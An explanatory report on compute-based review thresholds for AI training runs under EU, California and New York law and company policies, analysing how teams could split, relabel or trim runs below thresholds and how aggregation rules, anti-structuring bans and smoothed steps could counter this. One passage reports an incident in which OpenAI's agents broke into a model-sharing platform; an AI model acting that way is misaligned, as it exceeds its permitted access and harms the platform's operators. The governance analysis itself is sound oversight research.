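# Splitting, relabeling and bunching of AI experiments below review thresholds

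## What a review threshold is, and three ways work ends up below it

A review threshold is a size limit above which an AI developer must report a training experiment, assess its risks or get approval for it. The European Union and California have set such limits in law, and AI companies can set their own for internal use. Work below the limit gets less scrutiny or none, so a team that wants to avoid delay or paperwork has a reason to keep its work small or make it look small. Splitting means dividing one piece of work into parts that each fall below the threshold. Relabeling means recording work under a category that gets less review. A team can also trim a run to just below the threshold. When many teams do this, the record of run sizes shows bunching, the term for an excess of cases just below a threshold, whatever the cause.

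### How developers count the size of a run

A training run is one continuous job, or series of jobs, that uses data to adjust a model's parameters. Parameters are the numbers, often many billions, that determine the model's output. A language model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it.

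Engineers usually state the size of a run as its training compute, the total count of arithmetic steps, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For many language models a short formula comes close:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter per token, which gives the six in the formula. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to developers alongside a hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of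 that speed they reach in practice.

Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. One example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it comes to more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Regulators like the measure partly because one number stands in for two and developers can estimate it easily. Developers also know roughly how much compute a large run will take before it starts, because they set aside chips and time in advance, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A size limit also exempts small experiments from review. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, treats compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve notification and closer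 scrutiny, with later evaluations and risk assessments helping to decide which safeguards fit.

A filter of this kind flags some models it shouldn't and misses others it should flag. The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather, and under the guidelines it would not count as general-purpose.

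### The public thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion.

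The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and those whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total for the rest of the model's life. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2, 2026.

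A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A European provider that stays below 10^25 FLOP has a favorable presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

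The guidelines add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission will normally regard a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it generates text, speech, images or video. That classification brings lighter duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The threshold is the Commission's own interpretation of the Act, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

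California's threshold is ten times higher than the main European one. SB 53, a 2025 state law, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. As enacted, it requires them to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model of that size and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

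It is now unclear how much of the frontier lies above 10^26. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less compute than that, including some that pushed capabilities forward. This holds even when counting the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

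According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models. He also said that reliance on that threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which it expects to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

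David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher, and warns that the cost would fall on smaller developers. Anthropic's restriction to large developers would partly address that concern, if lawmakers kept it. Outsiders would find it harder to settle the disagreement over how much compute leading models use, because laboratories usually keep those figures secret.

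### Triggers inside companies

Companies can also decide for themselves when to reassess a model. Anthropic's policy once relied on compute for this but no longer does. Versions up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in training methods. They also called for evaluations at set intervals. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round of evaluations three days late.

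A complete rewrite in February 2026 replaced this scheme. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those already covered, either from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automating research. This includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

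The public release of a significantly more capable model calls for a separate analysis between reports. So does a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risk, which starts a 30-day clock. These rules set no compute threshold, so a team has no figure to stay below. But whether an analysis is required depends on what the company's staff determine and when they determine it.

They also apply mainly to models in use, inside or outside the company. A researcher planning a training run instead needs to know how large it may be before someone has to approve it, who that person is, and whether the run's stated purpose changes the answer. Very little is public about tiered review of single experiments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on review before internal deployment, but that review is for models about to go into use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding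 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* cover the allocation of compute across the company as a whole. Without the rules and the logs of individual runs, outsiders cannot tell how often teams split or relabel their work, or whether they do so at all.

### An invented example

The following laboratory and its rule are invented. The laboratory reviews every run of 10^24 FLOP or more, counts each job in its log as a separate run, and exempts ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect. A team plans to train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens:

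6 × (70 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twice the limit. The work would take 49 days on 1,000 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second.

The team could instead split the plan into three stages of about 1.67 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^23 FLOP each. Each later stage starts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. If the team also carries over the other settings of the training program, the result is essentially the model that one uninterrupted job would have produced. But the stages appear in the log as three separate 16-day runs, each 30% below the limit.

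A team can also relabel the run, keeping its full size and its 49 days but logging it as an ablation so that the exemption covers it. The label describes the run's purpose, and the arithmetic can be identical whether the run is exploratory or production. An exploratory run is meant to teach the team something, and the team doesn't intend to use the resulting parameters in a product. A production run yields parameters that the team means to deploy or build into a deployed model. The EU's guidelines use the same distinction when they leave some exploratory research out of the count.

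To bring the run just under the threshold, the team gives up more than half of its planned training data, cutting it to 2.3 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A single run of that size is not bunching. An auditor would call it bunching only if the log held more runs between, say, 9 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP than expected from the number of runs just below and above that range.

Estimation error also matters this close to the limit. The European Commission lets providers report estimates with a 30% margin. If the invented laboratory allowed the same margin, a run honestly logged at 9.7 × 10^23 could have used 1.26 × 10^24.

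### Reduction, avoidance and evasion

Each of these log entries could come from conduct that a reviewer would welcome, tolerate or punish, depending on what the team did and what it said about its work.

In a real reduction, the team does less and accepts the result. If it stops training at 2.3 trillion tokens, its model is probably weaker than the one it planned, and a rule meant to concentrate review on the largest runs has worked as intended. But less compute does not necessarily mean less risk. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes the low compute of the recent Claude models to rapid algorithmic progress. A developer with better methods can train a stronger model than last year's and still fall below a fixed threshold without trying to.

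Lawful avoidance keeps the work the same but changes its form so that the rule, as written, does not apply to it. The invented laboratory counts each job separately, so a team that openly logs its three stages, with the checkpoints that connect them, has complied even if it chose three stages only to stay under the limit. The record is true, and the gap is in the rule. Managers can close that gap by changing what the rule counts. If it added the stages together, for example, the same conduct would need review.

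In evasion, the rule applies to the work, but the team hides this with a false description. It might label the work an "ablation" while planning to ship the model, or record related stages as unrelated projects when the rule would add them together. Redrafting the rule does little against a team willing to lie, so the laboratory needs a way to check the record and a penalty for falsifying it.

An auditor who sees only the sizes and labels of runs cannot tell whether a team was avoiding review. A run may have been split into three linked stages because the hardware failed twice. A run just under the limit may have used all the data the team had. A run labeled as an ablation may have been one, with a label that became misleading only when the results were so good that the company decided two months later to build a product on the model. The auditor also needs to know what the team planned at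 the start, what happened to the model afterwards, and what the rule counted at the time.

There are four competing proposals for what to do. The first is to add related pieces of work together and forbid deliberate splitting, as US law does with cash deposits that customers break up to keep a bank from reporting them. The second is to increase review requirements gradually around the threshold, so that researchers gain less by staying just under it. The third is to stop relying on compute and review by capability or by company instead. The fourth is to make review inside the laboratory so easy and so trusted that few researchers would bother to avoid it. The choice depends largely on whether a cluster of runs just below a threshold shows evasion, whether reviewers can tell exploratory work from production work, and whether they can catch split runs without accusing innocent teams.

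## The case for adding up the pieces and forbidding deliberate splitting

Supporters of a fixed size limit can defend it while admitting that some teams will split their runs. They argue that the limit is easy to apply and that its main weakness has a known fix, which is to add up the pieces and forbid deliberate splitting. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that developers can estimate training compute in advance and others can verify it afterwards. Researchers can make the estimate by multiplying parameters by training tokens by six. A rule that relies on a reviewer's sense of risk loses much of this advantage, because researchers can't look up in advance whether a reviewer will find a project worrying.

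Splitting defeats the limit only if the rule compares each piece with the limit separately. An aggregation rule therefore adds related pieces together before comparing the total with the limit, and a ban on deliberate splitting penalizes people who divide their work to avoid review. Aggregation requires no proof of intent, but it covers only the relationships its drafters named. The ban can cover arrangements nobody foresaw, but someone has to prove intent. US law on cash transactions uses both.

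### Cash deposits in US law

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require reports of large cash transactions. Under the Treasury's rules, a bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. Filing the report does not imply wrongdoing or stop the transaction.

A customer with $18,000 might try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon. Under the aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they add up to more than $10,000 in, or more than $10,000 out, during one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day. So the bank must report the two deposits if it connects them.

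The rule does not add Monday's deposit to Tuesday's, or a deposit at one bank to a deposit at another. The duty to report falls on the bank, not the customer, and in the 1980s federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a customer who broke up a deposit had committed a crime. Congress settled the matter in 1986 by creating the offense of structuring, 31 U.S.C. 5324. The statute forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or help to, in order to evade the reporting requirement.

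The Treasury defines structuring much more broadly than the aggregation rule defines a single transaction. Structuring can involve any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, and the cash need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Depositing $9,000 at each of five banks on five different days triggers no report but may still be structuring. The source of the money doesn't matter, so a shopkeeper who honestly earned the $45,000 commits the offense by depositing it this way to avoid a report, but not by making the same deposits because the shop takes in about $9,000 a day.

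In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a reporting requirement, was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. After the staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, he bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. He knew about the reports and meant to avoid them, but the penalty clause covered people "willfully violating" the ban, and the majority took this to require knowledge that structuring was illegal. Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people sometimes keep their deposits small for other reasons, such as a fear of burglars or a wish to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

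Congress reversed the result within the year. It gave the structuring offense its own penalty clause and left out the word "willfully". Prosecutors must still prove that the accused knew of the reporting requirement and acted to evade it, but they no longer have to prove that the accused knew structuring was a crime. The basic maximum sentence is five years in prison.

A laboratory that writes its own ban has to make the same choice. Under the *Ratzlaf* standard, an engineer who split a run to avoid review would escape blame by showing that nobody had told the staff splitting was forbidden. Under the standard Congress adopted, that engineer would still be responsible, but a colleague who had never heard of the review threshold would not be. Either way, the laboratory needs evidence of what its staff knew, and a notice on the form that launches a training run would supply most of it.

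The comparison with banking is weaker when it comes to who does the reporting. A bank has no part in its customer's plans and has its own legal duty to file, whereas an AI developer reports on itself. Inside a laboratory, the nearest thing to a bank is the group that operates the shared computing cluster, which can see every job and has no stake in one research team's deadline. No such party stands between a developer and a government unless the law brings in a cloud provider or an auditor. The cash rules have also led to seizures from innocent people, which is a reason to be cautious about copying their penalties.

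### Divided contracts and artificial tax arrangements

European procurement law forbids splitting without making it a crime. Public authorities in the EU must open contracts above certain values to bidders from across the Union, and a town that prefers a local builder could avoid this by dividing one large job into several small ones. Article 5 of Directive 2014/24 forbids an authority from subdividing a procurement "with the effect" of escaping the rules, unless objective reasons justify the division. The authority therefore has to explain why it divided the work, and nobody has to prove what its officials intended.

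Under the directive's ordinary aggregation rules, an authority that awards a project in lots must also add up their values, and it may have to count recurring purchases over twelve months. The EU's Court of Justice decides whether contracts belong together by asking whether they serve a single economic and technical function. In 2012 it ruled against Germany over a municipality that had commissioned architects' work on one public hall in stages. An authority can still leave small lots out of the full procedure if they make up no more than 20% of the total value.

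No list of related transactions can cover every device for avoiding tax, so many countries have adopted a general anti-avoidance rule. A 2016 EU directive requires one for corporate tax. National authorities must ignore an arrangement when calculating tax if one of its main purposes is a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law, and if it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. A laboratory could write a similar rule for training runs. If a team divides, times or describes its work mainly to stay below the review threshold, reviewers would treat the work as one correctly described run.

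Critics object that nobody can tell in advance what such a rule forbids, so the limit loses the predictability that made a bright line attractive. Suppose the team in the invented example wants to start this week, so it settles for a model with 30 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. That reduces its run to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the laboratory's limit of 10^24. The team has avoided review deliberately, but by doing what the limit encourages. If every run below the line invites questions about motive, cautious teams will ask for reviews they don't need, and others will stop writing down their reasons.

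Careful drafting answers much of this. The general rule can be limited to how a team divides, times or describes work that it actually carries out, so that training a smaller model never violates it. The numerical limit and the aggregation rule would still decide nearly every case. Because the general rule covers what they miss, drafters can keep these specific rules short instead of trying to anticipate every way to avoid review.

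The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, adopted in 2013, restrains the tax authority that applies it. The authority carries the burden of proof and must ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. A laboratory could set up a small panel of the same kind and let teams ask it for a ruling before they start. It could also keep the sanction mild. If the only consequence is that three runs are reviewed as one, a mistaken decision delays an innocent team, which is far less harm than a mistake under the structuring statute can do.

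### What AI laws already add together

European AI law has a broad aggregation rule. Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything a provider does to a model from the "large pre-training run" onward, the main run that builds its general abilities, belongs to the same model. The Commission reads the word "model" broadly because developers combine, compress and retrain their models in ways that make it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by giving a later stage a new name. Hiring another company to carry out that stage does not restart it either, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

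This starting point alone might have let a provider call the first third of its training an experiment and date the model's start from the second third. The guidelines prevent this with a rule about existing weights, the trained values of a model's parameters. If a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, the compute that produced those weights counts toward the total.

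A provider that generates its own training text and does not publish it must also count the compute used to generate that text, including any it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. This applies to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the guidelines include only compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters.

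Because providers of models below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking their compute, the rule also covers models that cross the threshold gradually. A model might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run and then go through two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^24 each. Its total would be 9.5 × 10^24 after the first round and would cross the threshold during the second. If the provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

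Outside companies that modify a model face a looser rule. They become the provider of the modified version only if their work uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be more than 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. If a company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. The test is a proportion because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the bar as high enough that most fine-tuning will not reach it.

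However, the test applies to each modification separately. Suppose three unrelated companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute behind the version it received. The final model has taken 2.2 times the original compute, yet no company has crossed the one-third line. A percentage test without a running total can therefore miss a large change even when no one has done anything wrong.

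Distillation leaves a bigger gap. A smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, and the guidelines do not count the compute that trained the teacher toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of unpublished text, at about two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 8 × 10^23. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, takes 1.8 × 10^24. Under the guidelines the smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10^24, far below 10^25, though training its teacher took about fourteen times as much. If the company sells access to the teacher, it has separate duties for that model. If it keeps the teacher in-house, whether those duties apply depends on how it uses the model, since the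 guidelines treat a model as on the market when it runs internal processes essential to a product or service.

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has a shorter aggregation rule. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer toward the 10^26 threshold. A company also becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model if it "intends to use" that much compute on it. A company that plans to reach the threshold in three stages is therefore covered from the first stage, if someone can prove the plan existed.

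SB 53's definition of a frontier model does not mention merged weights, synthetic data or distillation. The law adds together the revenue of affiliated companies to determine whether a developer is large, but it has no equivalent wording for their compute. Neither its definitions nor its duties for developers ban splitting. The nearest provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. That could catch some false labels, but not a split the developer records openly. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, which gives the state a regular chance to fill these gaps.

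The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. But it counted only the cost of the final training run. The law firm Cooley reports in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amended act dropped both the cost threshold and the distillation clause.

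The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's sentence on later fine-tuning almost word for word. It also defines a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert", which could allow the state to treat cooperating companies as one developer. Neither state's version bans splitting. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement it. The office could add anti-splitting language to those rules if it reads its powers broadly enough.

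The federal proposals of 2026 put more weight on company size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would add a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer. For three years, it would also restrict state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which might suspend the counting rules in California and New York.

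The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July, would set tiered duties based on the developer's size. The sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and ongoing assessments, but not a ban on dividing training runs. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December.

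### Proposals for a fuller count

Some researchers want the count to cover much more than these laws do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute and technical costs that go into a developer's project, including data preparation, teacher models and testing, but not salaries or hardware purchases. It also proposes treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot divide a model between them and each stay below the limit.

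Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose makers reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the more powerful model that served as its teacher. In the invented distillation example above, counting the whole project would put the smaller model at 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the European threshold, instead of 2.6 × 10^24.

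Casper and colleagues make two main exceptions. Developers may leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if they can justify this to an auditor. They may also leave out open models and datasets that they obtained for free from others, because these are available to everyone and the compute used to make them is often poorly recorded. But a developer could exploit this second exception by publishing a half-trained model and then building on it as a free resource. The paper therefore suggests that regulators count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

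They would also require an itemized report of estimates and exemptions, with a justification for each. This may be their most useful proposal for an auditor looking for split runs. A developer that leaves out a stage of training must either defend the omission in writing or conceal it, and concealment is much easier to punish than an ambiguous log.

Another proposal, which Casper and colleagues prefer, is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers review. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none, so a developer can shift a project from one measure to the other. To avoid review under this proposal, the developer would have to get both numbers below their limits. New York's original act required a model to exceed both limits, so getting one number below its limit was enough.

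The table compares the broadest of these counts with current law.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 threshold | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted, unless it only reduces risk |
| Existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Counted | Not mentioned separately | Counted, unless free and open from others |
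| Generating unpublished training data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not mentioned | Counted, unless free and open from others |

One drawback of counting a whole project is that somebody has to decide where it ends. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research may feed into several models and that some cases will stay unclear. They also disagree with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, over whether to count discarded branches of training.

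Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, consider how much ability each operation adds as well as the total number of operations. They recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, citing evidence that fine-tuning at 14.4% of that compute raises performance by about 2%, a statistically significant amount. The paper addresses the law of early 2025, and its American proposals concern Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked.

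For other techniques, they want regulators to account for the compute saved. Using an existing model to teach a new one can cut the compute the new model needs by up to a factor of ten. Model expansion, which enlarges a trained model and continues its training, saves between 20% and 76%. They also want regulators to consider inference compute, which a model uses to answer questions after training. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal usually makes up for using about 100 times less in training.

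These ranges are too wide to decide a close case. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model by expansion. If expansion saved 20%, training from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. If it saved 76%, the figure would be 2.5 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. A plain sum ignores real differences between methods, but it is the better trigger for a legal duty because two engineers with the same log should get the same answer. The savings estimates are more useful for identifying models below the threshold that deserve a closer look.

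### A sum that follows the checkpoints

Instead of comparing each job separately with its limit of 10^24 FLOP, the invented laboratory could use a lineage-based sum. Lineage is the record of which checkpoints, merged weights and generated data a model was built from. In its simplest form, the sum follows the weights alone:

lineage total = compute of the new run + compute of every earlier run whose weights went into it

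In the three-stage plan, the first stage takes 7 × 10^23 FLOP and needs no review. The second takes the same amount but starts from the first stage's checkpoint, so the total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and the team must go to review before launching it, about 16 days into a 49-day plan. The third stage would bring the total to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The sum is the same even if a hardware failure caused the break after the first stage, so the reviewer doesn't have to accuse anyone of deliberate splitting.

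When a laboratory merges models, the sum must count each earlier run only once. Suppose two teams start from the same checkpoint, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and each adds 3 × 10^23. Each branch totals 9 × 10^23, below the limit. If the laboratory averages the two sets of weights, the merged model took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Adding the two branch totals would give 1.8 × 10^24, counting the shared checkpoint twice. The merge itself takes almost no compute, so a rule that covered only training jobs would miss it.

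A lineage-based sum still lets the first stage run without review. A ban on deliberate splitting covers the case where the team planned all three stages from the start and so should have been reviewed before the first. California's "intends to use" wording and the EU's duty to estimate the total in advance both depend on what the developer plans. The laboratory could ask on its launch form whether the team expects to continue from the resulting checkpoint, and how far. A team that plans three stages and answers no has made a false statement, and the laboratory can act on that without deciding whether the split was artificial.

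Another difficulty is that a lineage total never falls. Once a model has reached 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, even a fine-tuning job of 10^20 produces a total above the limit. Sending every such job to review would overwhelm the reviewers and frustrate everyone else, so the laboratory needs a second threshold for growth since the last review. Applying the Commission's one-third figure for outside modifiers here would allow another 7 × 10^23 FLOP before the next review. The 15% figure from Pistillo and Villalobos would allow about 3.2 × 10^23. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25.

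Whichever figure it chooses, the laboratory must keep a running total of growth since that review. If it tests each job separately against a 15% limit, a team can add 14% three times and increase the compute behind the model by more than 40% without another review.

### Which runs belong together

Every aggregation rule must define what makes two pieces of work related. Shared weights are the easiest test to apply consistently, because a good log shows which checkpoint a run started from. But this test misses related work that doesn't share weights. A team might train ten models from scratch at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each to find the best recipe for an eleventh. The ten runs use 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, nine times the invented laboratory's limit, but each has a lineage total of only 9 × 10^23. The test also misses distillation unless the rule tracks generated data as well.

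Counting the compute inherited through shared weights can also bring too many projects under review. A small team that downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is over the limit before it does any training of its own. That makes sense if reviewers care about what the finished model can do, since the inherited compute matters no matter who did the original training. If they care about the abilities the team is adding, they should look at how much compute it adds, as the EU does for those who modify another developer's model.

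A test of common purpose would connect the ten recipe experiments, much as European judges connect contracts that serve one economic and technical function. But the team describes its own purpose, and a team willing to relabel a production run as exploratory can just as easily describe one project as three. A reviewer would have to check whether the descriptions are accurate, which takes time and expertise that a numerical rule was supposed to save.

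The laboratory could instead add up everything one team does. The organization chart makes this simple, but a busy team would cross the limit just by running thirty unrelated small experiments, while a large project shared between two teams might stay below it. New York's phrase about people acting in concert addresses the second problem, though someone still has to show that the two teams were working together.

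The cash rule relies mainly on a time window, which works partly because money is interchangeable. A bank can add up a customer's deposits for a day without asking what the cash is for. Training runs are not interchangeable, and they last longer. Each stage of the invented run takes 16 days, so a one-week window would never add two full stages together. A 90-day window would cover all three stages if the team ran them back to back, but it would also count everything else the team trained in that period. With any fixed window, a team could keep stages from being added together by waiting long enough between them.

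A sensible rule would automatically add up runs that share weights, however far apart in time, because this relies on records and does not ask honest teams to defend themselves. Purpose, team and timing are better used as reasons to ask a question. If one team starts several similar runs within a few weeks and each stops just short of the review threshold, the laboratory can ask for an objective reason, as procurement law requires for a divided contract. A log showing two hardware failures would settle the matter in minutes, but a team with no such record might need days to reconstruct why it made an ordinary engineering choice, so the laboratory should be slow to treat a weak answer as proof of evasion.

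## The case for smoothing the step at the threshold

Aggregation rules and bans are meant to block the ways teams stay below a threshold, but they leave the incentive to do so in place. Tax economists would start with that incentive. People crowd just below a line when crossing it slightly adds a large burden, so the remedy is to make the added burden small. If a run of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP required only an hour more paperwork than a run of 0.99 × 10^24, few teams would bother to split, relabel or trim the larger run.

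This argument comes from research on taxes, and hardly anyone seems to have applied it to AI in print. Pistillo and Villalobos come close when they quote the complaint that a compute threshold rewards providers for fitting models under it without making them less dangerous. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from 2024, comes closer. It cites the incentive problems that economists have documented in the Dodd-Frank Act, a US law that regulates banks more strictly above a certain size. It argues that the problem is harder for AI because banks want to grow, whereas developers already try to cut compute because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. But the essay proposes that regulators stop using compute as a trigger for regulating models, except perhaps for reporting at the frontier, and does not discuss smoothing the step.

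### Kinks and notches

Economists distinguish two kinds of threshold, notches and kinks. Going slightly over a notch makes the total burden jump by a fixed amount, while going slightly over a kink adds little, because only the burden on each further unit changes. Ordinary income tax brackets are kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) gives the US Saver's Credit as an example of a notch. A married couple with an income of $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate was 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost them $600.

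Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, worked out how a notch changes the spread of incomes. They assume that the counterfactual distribution, the estimated spread of incomes without a threshold, is smooth, and then add a notch. People who would have earned slightly more than the line can drop down to it, work less and still have more money after tax, so nobody who understands the schedule should stay where they were. People higher up face a trade-off, because dropping to the line saves the tax but costs them more in earnings. The marginal buncher is the highest earner who still drops down, for whom both choices are equally good. Everyone between the line and the marginal buncher drops to the line, which leaves a spike there and an empty zone just above.

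A kink produces a smaller spike than a step does, and it leaves no empty zone just above the threshold. People who would have earned more than the marginal buncher also cut back a little, and they fill that zone.

Some people always remain in the zone above a real notch, because of what economists call frictions: changing one's income takes effort, and many people don't notice the rule. In the Pakistani tax records that Kleven and Waseem studied, about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed stayed in the zone where they would plainly have gained by earning less. People who had filed taxes before were less likely to make this mistake. A laboratory should expect frictions too, since some teams book chips months ahead and others have never read the review rule. A new threshold may therefore look harmless in its first year and distort more runs later, as staff learn where it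 is.

Pakistan also smoothed the step in a 2008 reform, which let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule, which had notches, and a new one with kinks, so anyone minimizing tax faced only kinks. The clusters at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant clusters at the new kinks. This result is encouraging, but wage earners can't easily fine-tune their salaries. An engineer can change the length of a training run by editing one number, so some runs might still cluster at a kink, even though salaries didn't.

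### How bunching depends on the size of the step

The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for kinks that converts the size of a cluster into a measure of how strongly people respond. Simplified from the versions in Slemrod and in Kleven and Waseem, it reads:

e ≈ [B / (h × z)] × [(1 − t) / Δt]

Here z is the income at the kink, t is the tax rate on an extra dollar just below it, and Δt is the rise in that rate at the kink. B is the excess mass, the number of taxpayers at the kink beyond the number expected there under the counterfactual distribution. The density h is the number of taxpayers per dollar of income at the kink in the counterfactual distribution. The result, e, is the elasticity, the percentage by which people raise their income when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%.

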